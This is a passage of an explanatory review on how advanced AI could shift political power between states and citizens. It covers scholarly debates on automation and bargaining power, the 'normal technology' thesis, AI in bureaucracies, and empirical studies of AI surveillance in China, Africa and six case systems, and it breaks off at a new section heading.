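Agencies would also become what Bullock and colleagues call system-level bureaucracies, in which software handles the cases and few officials deal with the public. Decisions could become more predictable, and agencies might follow the legislature's instructions more faithfully. But unless someone deliberately designs the system to spread control, very few people will end up making the decisions. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes a related theory, that democracy flourished in the last century because technology favoured decentralised economies and governments. AI that streamlined the bureaucracy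 could favour centralisation instead.

The third channel could give citizens more of a say. Researchers have proposed digital twins, AI models of individual citizens that could comment on policies or vote on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues think it would be reasonable to use a twin as a proxy if it represented its owner correctly in 99 per cent of cases. Even that error rate could matter, because if every error moved a vote from one side to the other, the gap between the sides would change by two percentage points. Twins would give a government much better information about what people want, but no more reason to act on it.

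In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Bullock's co-author Samuel Hammond imagines how the American state might become too weak. In his scenario, income shifts from labour to capital, and AI accountants make everyone's taxes so complicated that audits collapse. AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, so businesses turn to private arbitration. Regulators can't keep up with the economy, and consumers come to trust private safety ratings. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and camera networks, and after 2040 some cities become company towns with checkpoints.

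Hammond cites Uber and other ride-hailing companies as a precedent. Taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and private platforms took over much of the standard-setting. But New York's taxi commission still licenses the platforms' drivers, and in 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for their cars. Hammond offers the scenario, in which the government hardly adapts for two decades, as informed speculation.

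Kulveit and his co-authors assume that governments will be able to tax AI, while Hammond expects them to fail. Which danger a country faces depends largely on whether its government can do so. If it can, it may no longer need its people. If it can't, it will still need them but may have little to offer them, and private owners will hold the power. Those owners owe people only what a contract promises, and a person with no income cannot pay for a better contract or move to another company town. Both outcomes could occur at the same time in different countries.

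### Votes, rival elites and partial automation

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind treat people as onlookers. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it, and barely discusses conflict. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, the Swing rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. AI also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers. He adds that Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions that a single worldwide outcome is unlikely.

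These examples are good evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that they would win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI, but at a time when the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when many people may not yet see a reason for it.

Retired people are a stronger counterexample. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

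Elites might also split, since politicians, generals and the owners of AI have different interests, and a losing faction may look for popular support. Britain's Conservatives extended the vote to many urban working men in 1867 while competing with the Liberals. This could happen again wherever elections still decide who governs. In an autocracy with automated police, a faction would gain more by winning over whoever controls the police than by seeking public support.

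AI ownership could be spread widely, and governments would then have to bargain with many owners as they now bargain with many workers. Carvalho fears concentrated ownership on the assumption that the best systems will continue to need huge investments and secret knowledge. But broad ownership could also give dangerous capabilities to people the state cannot police.

Automation might also be slow or never reach some jobs, and the people doing the remaining work would then gain leverage. Kulveit and his co-authors present a simple model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Wages probably rise because the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks, which makes the people who do them more valuable, and collapse once too many people compete for too few tasks. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that citizens' bargaining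 power was safe. A small group of indispensable engineers might keep its leverage longest, but it would probably bargain mainly for itself.

### How much automation it would take

Every state so far has needed either a productive population or, like the Gulf monarchies, enough money to hire other people. AI would remove this limit on states only at a very high level of automation. AI and robots would have to do most of the mental and physical work behind the state's revenue, as well as its policing and defence, and the state would have to be able to tax or own them. Kulveit and his co-authors treat the exact tipping points as an open research question.

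Some of the ways people have ended or changed regimes would fail sooner than others. Strikes and tax boycotts could stop winning large concessions even while people still produced half of the state's income, as in the invented example. A divided elite or a lost war could still bring down a government that needed no workers. Among the remedies, courts and elections would work as long as officials obeyed them, but collective bargaining would weaken with each job a machine could do.

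The test about measured effects cannot be applied yet, because no government gets most of its revenue from AI. The early signs would be a falling share of revenue from taxes on wages in countries that tax AI successfully, and falling total revenue in countries that fail to.

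## Why some scholars expect continuity: slow adoption, old institutions and misled rulers

A government could do without its citizens' work only after AI had spread through most of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this spread to take decades, as they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The political scientist Henry Farrell also expects continuity, because he thinks AI resembles markets and bureaucracies more than a new species. He and others add that AI may mislead the rulers who rely on it.

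### Why inventions take decades to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages of progress that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products. People and organisations then adopt the products, and often have to change how they work before they gain much. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in society.

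Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. A police force that added a language model to an unreformed records office might likewise gain little.

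On this view, the early adoption of generative AI (AI that produces text or images) is less dramatic than it looks. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults were using it. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent in three years, but they cost far more than chatbots. Most people also used chatbots so little that the tools accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

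Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or circumstances, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Complex models can fail in ways that testers don't anticipate. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly detected what doctors already knew. A system trained on police files to predict sedition could fail in the same way, because it might identify only people whom officers already suspected.

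### Capability without power

*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power. A model might plan an arrest as well as any police chief, but it cannot carry it out unless someone gives it officers, records and legal authority. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people and organisations to remain in control even when AI is far more advanced, and they expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. The Ezra Klein Show presented Narayanan's case in *Intelligence Isn't Power* in October 2026.

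Narayanan and Kapoor still count mass surveillance, authoritarianism and the concentration of power among AI's serious risks. They think these risks become more important if AI is a normal technology. Their reason, which is close to the accelerant claim, is that the risks come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends and so amplify problems a society already has.

The distinction between capability and power is a good reason to doubt that a clever machine will take over by itself, but it is much less reassuring about a ruler who uses AI. He already has prisons, police and legal authority, so AI could supply the labour he lacks without having any power of its own.

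### How the prediction looks in late 2026

Software engineering is the hardest test so far of the case for continuity, because AI has advanced furthest there and people have adopted it fastest. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code but employment of software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He says this is because writing code was only about a third of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, and they check, deliver and maintain it. That work has expanded to fill the time AI saved.

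The wider economy also fits the expectation of slow change. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs because American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) finds people's adoption of generative AI so ordinary that he calls it boring. However, national averages can hide losses among particular groups. Very rapid change could already have refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but the prediction covers decades, so eighteen months of slow change cannot yet prove it right.

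Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, so evidence about AI research matters more than that field's small share of the economy suggests. *At a glance*, an index of their essays, lists an August 2026 report, based on two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports that agents did all the engineering needed to tackle questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are not many, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than the one that did most of the work.

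Kapoor and Narayanan have had to qualify their argument about risk more. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its dangers can emerge without warning, even to its developers, and he would accept extraordinary government action in response. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such action is costly and often ineffective. They also say that slow adoption protects jobs but does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

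Critics have also objected to the word "normal". The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* suggests that the view seems to allow for systems that could replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, and that nobody would normally call that normal. If so, slow adoption would give a free society more time to prepare for such systems, but it would not necessarily lead to a safer outcome. A society could waste much of that time. Narayanan says in the Persuasion interview that social media had massive effects for well over a decade before research and policy began to catch up.

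Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to see beyond the next few decades. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but could not have predicted computers. Their essay is therefore a strong argument about that period, but it is much less informative about a world in which machines could do all the work of a police force.

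### Would secret police adopt AI as slowly as firms do?

We can learn little from national adoption figures about the organisations that matter most for political control. If every Stasi officer had started using a new tool in the same week, the adoption rate in a survey of all East Germans would hardly have changed.

Some of the things that slow AI adoption in a hospital or a bank are weaker in a security service. The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for risky systems but exempts those used only for military or national security purposes. A hospital may be sued if its software misses sepsis, but a secret police force may face no penalty for arresting the wrong man. A state can also order people to comply, while a firm has to persuade its customers. China's Health Code reached about 200 cities within weeks of its launch in February 2020. It was a simple system that ran on phones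 people already carried, so it needed little of the rebuilding that delayed the benefits of electricity.

Other obstacles do slow governments' adoption of AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe how the branches of the American armed forces use words so differently that the Defense Department runs a programme to agree on definitions. An intelligence agency merging several old sets of files will face the same problem. Agencies also guard their information from one another, and officers may resist a tool that makes their own skills less valuable. But language models are very good at translating between the vocabularies of different offices, so AI could reduce some of the obstacles to its own adoption.

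States have been slow to adopt new methods of criminal risk prediction, but much of this caution comes from places where defendants have lawyers and regulators can intervene. An autocracy may have neither, so the slow adoption may not show that states in general are as cautious as firms. In a democracy, the courts and laws that slow the adoption of AI are among the institutions that a would-be autocrat tries to weaken, so they could fail when people most need them.

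How fast a government adopts AI will also depend on what it wants AI to do. A few officials who use a model to break into an opponent's computer are like Kapoor and Narayanan's attacker, and they can start as soon as they have access to the model. Watching a whole population takes cameras, databases and people to follow up the results, so it is more like running a large company. Governments can buy such a system quickly and still use it badly for years. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that digital authoritarianism is spreading even in the United States and western Europe, but its spread doesn't show how advanced the technology is or how well it works.

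### Grain, prices and government files

Farrell's own case for continuity depends less on speed. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science, that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models with print, markets, bureaucracies and elections. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, as summarised by the model.

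Markets and governments also work by summarising. A buyer can learn what he needs to know about a good from its price, without knowing how anyone made it, and a census reduces each household to a few categories. Farrell and Shalizi call this coarse-graining, a term from physics for describing something complicated by keeping a few of its features and discarding the rest. No large society could function without it, but the choice of what to discard can make some people richer or more powerful at others' expense.

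Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could order a grade without inspecting each farmer's crop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grain scoring 60 or more for quality is grade one and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while anything lower is grade two and sells for 80 cents. One farmer brings a bushel that scores 70 and another brings one that scores 50. The owner of the grain elevator, where farmers deliver their crops for storage, pays them a total of $1.80. He mixes the grain into two bushels that score 60 and sells both as grade one for a total of $2.00. His 20-cent profit comes entirely from differences in quality that the grades don't record. The farmers knew they were losing money, but had trouble explaining how they were being cheated through a technical system of labels.

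A state that used a language model to sort its citizens could create similar winners and losers, and the losers might find it even harder to explain why they lost. The categories inside a model may not match any human idea, so people may be unable to tell which detail counted against someone. Models also work best on common cases, and may apply an old rule with unjustified confidence to an unusual case that might lead an official to rethink the rule.

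### Would AI make officials obey?

Farrell and Shalizi direct most of their criticism at the idea that advanced AI would make a bureaucracy carry out its leader's wishes perfectly. They quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, who wrote in 2025 that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have up to millions of agents ask how high. Ball connected this with the theory that an American president has absolute control over the executive branch. Bullock and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that AI could carry out administrative work quickly and predictably.

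According to Farrell and Shalizi, this is a mistaken picture of what officials do. Much of their work is choosing between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. In the 1930s, the American agency that ran public works had to balance stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help, and no formula could determine how much of one was worth how much of the other. A computer can find the best way to reach a defined goal, but it cannot settle a political disagreement about what the goal should be.

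This argument is convincing for a welfare office but less so for a secret police force. A ruler who wants only to stay in power has a simpler aim, and he may not mind if his agents pursue it crudely. He still has to make trade-offs, because he needs an economy that can pay for his army. But finding and detaining everyone who attended a meeting requires far less judgement than running a fair benefits system.

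The belief that AI will replace officials can also do harm before AI can replace them. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, either Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person answered that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. According to Farrell and Shalizi, such ideas appear to have been one of many influences on the cuts that followed. LawAI observed that the most advanced AI had not transformed the executive branch by 2026, which suggests that the jobs were not obsolete. But civil servants who lose their jobs can no longer delay or refuse an unlawful order.

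### Where the comparison with bureaucracy is weakest

The Science paper's claims about agents have held up least well. It said that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen AI agents had built a computer operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found serious gaps in the evidence. For example, Google's supposedly single prompt was many thousands of lines long, and the company released neither the code nor the records of the run. They still accepted that the run added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Farrell and Shalizi maintain that models tend to become less coherent the longer they reason, which may be true of some tasks but not others.

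Whether such a system is "really" an agent matters less for political control than for philosophy, because a ruler who wants to replace a clerk needs a machine that can process the files and has no reason to care whether it has intentions.

More fundamentally, the comparison with bureaucracy doesn't imply that the old limits on rulers will hold, because bureaucracy itself removed some of them. A medieval king had no lists of his subjects or their wages, so he could not conscript every young man or tax every wage. States that kept files on their whole populations could do both. Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors say that thinking of AI as a cultural technology should raise people's estimate of its potential impact, and they note that earlier such technologies contributed to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If AI mattered as much as the filing system did, it could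 fit a long historical pattern and still give rulers powers that none of them had before.

Farrell and Shalizi identify a candidate for such a power. Large organisations often fail to connect the facts they hold, because one sits in a field office in Nebraska, another in a database in Florida and a third in Washington. Language models can bring these facts together. People who fear the result point out that some freedoms have depended on the state's inability to combine everything it holds. Farrell and Shalizi expect the combined picture to be full of errors, and suggest that the worst outcome may look less like George Orwell's *1984* than like Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil*. In the film, an insect jams a printer, and the resulting mistakes lead the state to seize the wrong man, who dies in custody. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with AI will be harder to control than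 either enthusiasts or critics expect.

### What frightened people don't tell a ruler

Rulers who frighten people make it harder to find out what those people think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A dictator cannot tell how much support he has, because everyone has a reason to praise him, and the more he represses them, the less he can learn from their praise. A small example shows why more data doesn't solve the problem.

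| Share of people who oppose the ruler | Share of opponents who say so | Opposition the ruler can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

In every row the ruler sees the same 5 per cent of visible opposition. A system that reads millions more public posts can measure that figure more exactly, but he still cannot tell which row describes his country. He finds out only when people stop being afraid and visible opposition jumps to 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

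States can also mislead themselves without frightening anyone. James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify what they rule in order to manage it, then often remake it to fit the simplification. German foresters once measured forests by the timber they would yield and replanted them with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy, neither of which had appeared in their accounts.

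*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) applies these ideas to AI. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes its central claim, that AI can weaken autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" and worsening their understanding of the real world. A model that learns from censored newspapers and fearful citizens will reproduce what the censors allowed and the citizens dared to say. If officials act on its advice, the results become new data and the error can grow. Democracies have biased systems too. But when a hiring algorithm treats a racial group unfairly, the group's members can protest and have some chance of redress, while an autocrat may never hear about a similar mistake.

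Farrell and Shalizi cite more recent evidence, including Yang (2026), who argues that repression suppresses the open dissent an AI system would learn from to predict unrest. They also note that developers train Chinese models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. If officials come to depend on such models, politically awkward subjects may disappear from their view as well as the public's.

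### How far AI could solve the ruler's problem

The best reply is that rulers can use AI to read private messages as well as public speech. If four in five opponents are honest with their friends, a ruler who can read private messages would see 40 per cent opposition in the bottom row of the table instead of 5. Language models have made this kind of surveillance affordable on a national scale. But it yields honest information only while people think their messages are private. A ruler who also wants to frighten people has to let them know he is listening, so he cannot fully do both with the same system. A government could also train its models on text from freer countries, but people who live under censorship may express discontent in ways that foreigners don't.

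Officials can also mislead rulers, because they control many of the reports that reach the top. China's leaders have rewarded or sidelined provincial officials according to measures such as economic growth, and some officials responded by manipulating the numbers. Their superiors then looked for measures that were harder to fake. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became prime minister, reportedly told the American ambassador that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. AI could make such cross-checks on thousands of measures at once, but it is uncertain whether this would strengthen central control. Farrell and Shalizi accept that it might, but they expect junior officials to respond by planting flattering documents for the models to process.

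Autocrats also learned a good deal about their subjects before AI. Farrell and Shalizi note that even authoritarian states have used surveys and similar methods to find out what people wanted. The claim in *Spirals of Delusion* is therefore about degree, and outsiders can seldom check it because they rarely know whether a model or a nervous adviser misled a ruler.

According to the essay's subtitle, AI "Makes Dictators More Dangerous", and a ruler's mistakes often hurt his subjects before they hurt him. During China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid industrialisation that began in 1958, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests. The central government took grain based on those reports, and more than 30 million people starved, according to the figures Farrell and Shalizi cite. Mao Zedong still remained chairman of the Communist Party until he died in 1976.

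## Studies of AI surveillance in use

Chinese police forces publish many of their contracts, so economists have been able to compare the AI that police bought with the unrest that followed. The records cover facial recognition in the 2010s. They can help show whether an early form of AI gave rulers anything that databases, cameras and patrols had not, but they can't show what police could do with the language models of 2026.

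### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by companies that make facial recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

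Police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much figures typically vary), they bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest began, so the police were probably reacting to it.

It was harder to find out whether the AI prevented further unrest. Because police bought it for places prone to unrest, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside officials' control. They used a statistical procedure to search combinations of 18 weather measurements, along with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, for the best predictors of local unrest. They then tested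 whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

The study found that one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. If favourable weather normally led to four extra incidents, a prefecture with that much more AI would have had about three. The effect fell by half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no measurable difference.

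Although the weather was effectively random, the amount of AI was not, so prefectures with a lot of it may have differed in other ways. The researchers found that neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result. AI bought by public bodies such as schools, hospitals and banks had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect modern local government. However, the estimate for this civilian AI also pointed towards less unrest, and the estimate for police AI is so imprecise that chance could account for the gap between the two. The main result is statistically significant at the usual level in only two of its four versions.

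Beraja and colleagues identified AI contracts by the seller, so some may have been for other products, and a contract doesn't show whether the police ever used the system properly. They counted unrest from news reports, which could become rarer if officials who buy surveillance also discourage reporting. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated news of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in how sensitive they are.

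The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. In Xinjiang, where the state has monitored and detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale, provincial authorities signed almost 40 per cent of the security agencies' AI contracts. The study therefore misses much of the spending in the region where surveillance has been most intense.

Facial recognition probably reduced unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

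Their finding about police jobs may matter more to the dispute over whether AI poses a new kind of threat. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the first statistical evidence that AI can reduce a government's need for people to watch the streets. But the evidence covers new recruits, not the size of the whole force, and people still had to study the AI's output and make the arrests.

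The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Over the two years after a first police contract that followed local unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, a 49 per cent rise, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. In effect, spending on repression subsidised the technology that made repression easier. Beraja and colleagues see similar cycles outside AI, in Soviet aerospace and in the chemical industry of imperial Germany.

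### What databases and cameras had already done

China's police had used digital surveillance for years before facial recognition became common. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a national policing system that the government began to fund in 2001. The first phase consisted mostly of population databases, software that searched websites for keywords, and identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them.

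About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared counties in the two groups before and after 2005. Public security spending rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in the early group, depending on the method. At least at this stage, digital surveillance was associated with more spending on policing.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. The pilot counties then had, on average, about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than they would otherwise have had. This nearly doubled the number, since the average for all counties was 0.13, but it comes to only about 60 extra prisoners a year across all 660 places. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most activists by then, or that activists may have learned to hide, but he can't tell from his data which is right.

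His theory is that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people has to keep the discontented happy with public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. The budgets fit this theory, since annual security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more in the counties that finished early than elsewhere, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less. If the theory is right, surveillance can make people worse off even if the police never take an interest in them.

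The evidence for this part is mixed. The number of hospital beds grew more slowly in the pilot counties, but Xu found no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils. He also treats harvests as a sign of government support for farming, and found that grain and cotton output grew more slowly where the police had installed cameras. The slower growth could equally have happened because those counties were turning farmland into towns. The prefectures that finished the first phase early had won awards for their work on it, so their police may have been more ambitious in ways that the comparison doesn't fully account for.

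Despite these doubts, the study is useful as a baseline. The first phase used ordinary databases and keyword searches, and most of the street cameras were installed before facial recognition was reliable. The government later added facial recognition to the system, so the study's final years may reflect some use of AI. Digital tools seem to have made repression more targeted before AI played much part.

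Xu cites an even simpler example from Venezuela. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It did not have to predict their views, because they had already stated them. The government put their names into an easy-to-use program called Maisanta and gave copies to officials throughout the bureaucracy. The earnings of people on the list later fell by 5 per cent.

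### How people react to being watched

Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises later research in which Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people. Both discouraged political participation, but Xu argues that digital surveillance is less intrusive and can therefore spread quickly without much resistance. If he is right, a government could get much of the Stasi's deterrent effect with less resentment.

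Other researchers doubt that people accept surveillance so automatically. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments in China, asking more than 2,000 respondents about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. They argue that people's reactions depend on both how intrusive a measure is and whether they realise that the state intends to control them. This means that people who accept a camera as protection against thieves could stop supporting it once they learn that the police use it to find protesters.

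Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they also watch one another, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and learn how risky it really is to disobey. A study that measures behaviour soon after cameras are installed could therefore overstate their long-term effect. Another problem, for all surveys on this subject in China, is that people who fear surveillance may not admit to a researcher that they dislike it.

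### Who buys surveillance AI

Chinese companies also sell these systems abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021, 250 of them by China and 215 by the United States. The paper's averages for the 100 largest economies are more complicated than its title suggests.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
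|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries. They are also richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind, so the researchers compared purchases of surveillance AI with those of products such as drones and robots. Relative to those products, weak democracies and autocracies slightly preferred surveillance AI in general and strongly preferred China's. After adjusting for income and distance, the gap between China's likelihood of selling to these governments and to mature democracies was about 22 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such bias.

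Weak democracies and autocracies were also about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, though the estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Mature democracies did not respond this way. Imports of Chinese weapons followed much the same pattern. Governments facing unrest were apparently buying AI along with weapons, which suggests that they saw it as another tool for maintaining political control.

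The evidence on how AI imports affect elections is much weaker. Elections became less free and fair in countries that imported more Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the imports caused this, because a government that wants more control may buy cameras and rig elections at the same time. Imports from the United States during unrest were associated with a decline of similar size, though the estimate is less precise. The buyer's intentions may therefore matter more than which country the AI comes from.

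They also report that 1 of 21 countries with high imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with low imports. With so few countries, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

The list of deals comes largely from company announcements and news reports, so secrecy affects which deals appear on it. A company may not announce a sale to a notorious regime, and American firms may have more reason than Chinese ones to keep quiet. The main results barely changed when the researchers left American exports out of the comparison. The researchers know the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals, so the sale of a few cameras could count as much as the sale of a national control room.

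### Cameras in African cities

According to the Institute of Development Studies' report of March 2026, 11 African governments spent $2 billion on surveillance. Nigeria spent more than $470 million of that, or about $2 per Nigerian. Bencherif reports that Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment. The governments generally said they needed it to fight crime, but the researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduced crime. They also found that cameras were clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise and protests have taken place.

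That pattern is suspicious, though it doesn't prove a political motive. Protesters and opposition parties tend to gather in city centres, which also have government offices, banks and traffic that might be reasons to install cameras in any country. A stronger test would compare neighbourhoods with similar crime and traffic but different politics.

Bencherif goes further, arguing that the systems stop protests from forming at all because people know that the state can identify them. He does not say how many protests would otherwise have happened. He also cites research in 14 countries by CIPESA, an organisation that works on technology policy in Africa. The research found that free expression, public assembly and independent media declined where governments built surveillance without safeguards. Such governments may also arrest journalists and shut down the internet, so it is hard to say how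 much of the decline the surveillance caused.

Kenya is a counterexample to the strongest version of his argument. By June 2024, police in Nairobi had used a camera network supplied by the Chinese company Huawei for years. Crowds still broke into parliament that month to protest against tax rises, and the president withdrew the tax bill the next day.

### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

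Purchase statistics show little about how officials use a system once they have it. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez followed six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current operation.

| System | Where | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads vehicle number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for police suspects in public places |
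| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looks for possible welfare fraud |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifies suspected militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines data to flag people as security threats |
| Sfera | Moscow metro | Recognises passengers' faces |

The researchers looked for six features of authoritarian rule in how AI surveillance systems worked: rulers monopolising force, weaker oversight, safeguards with no real effect, control of information, repression before people act, and the exclusion of minorities or other groups from political life. They found many of the same causes in democracies and autocracies, including merged databases, gaps in the law, staff who ignored the rules and too much trust in automated decisions. They had expected the causes to differ sharply between the two.

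*Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes how Moscow police used Sfera to identify people who had attended earlier anti-government protests, so that they could arrest them before the next one. It also describes how Israeli officers could act on Lavender's recommendations without much human review, which left little opportunity to challenge a mistake.

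Political institutions still made a difference. The Chinese and Russian systems controlled information and used preemptive repression, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli systems. Citizens are much better off with a weak safeguard than with none if a court or newspaper can later strengthen it. But a weak safeguard can also reassure people so much that nobody tries to strengthen it.

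The study's most useful finding may be that scattered surveillance systems are dangerous as well as centralised ones. A security ministry that runs a large central system can escape ordinary oversight. When many towns, companies and police forces share a system, each can say that someone else is responsible for how it is used. People who warn about AI and tyranny usually focus on a single ruler with a single database, so they can miss the danger of shared systems.

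Six cases can't show how common any of these problems are. Sania and her co-authors chose systems with enough public information in English, which excludes the most secret ones, and they did not compare them with government AI that caused no trouble. Secrecy was not limited to autocracies either, since they could find more technical detail about the Chinese platform in Xinjiang than about Flock's number-plate readers. (Human rights investigators have studied the former closely, while Flock is a private company that can protect its commercial secrets.)

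They conclude that AI extends authoritarian practices and makes them cheaper, but does not create them. This agrees with the claim that AI speeds up existing trends, and they mention an older case, Nazi Germany's use of IBM technology to organise genocide. But they could hardly have reached any other conclusion, because they took their six features from research on earlier regimes and so had no category for anything truly new about AI.

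### Language models in China and immigration enforcement in the United States

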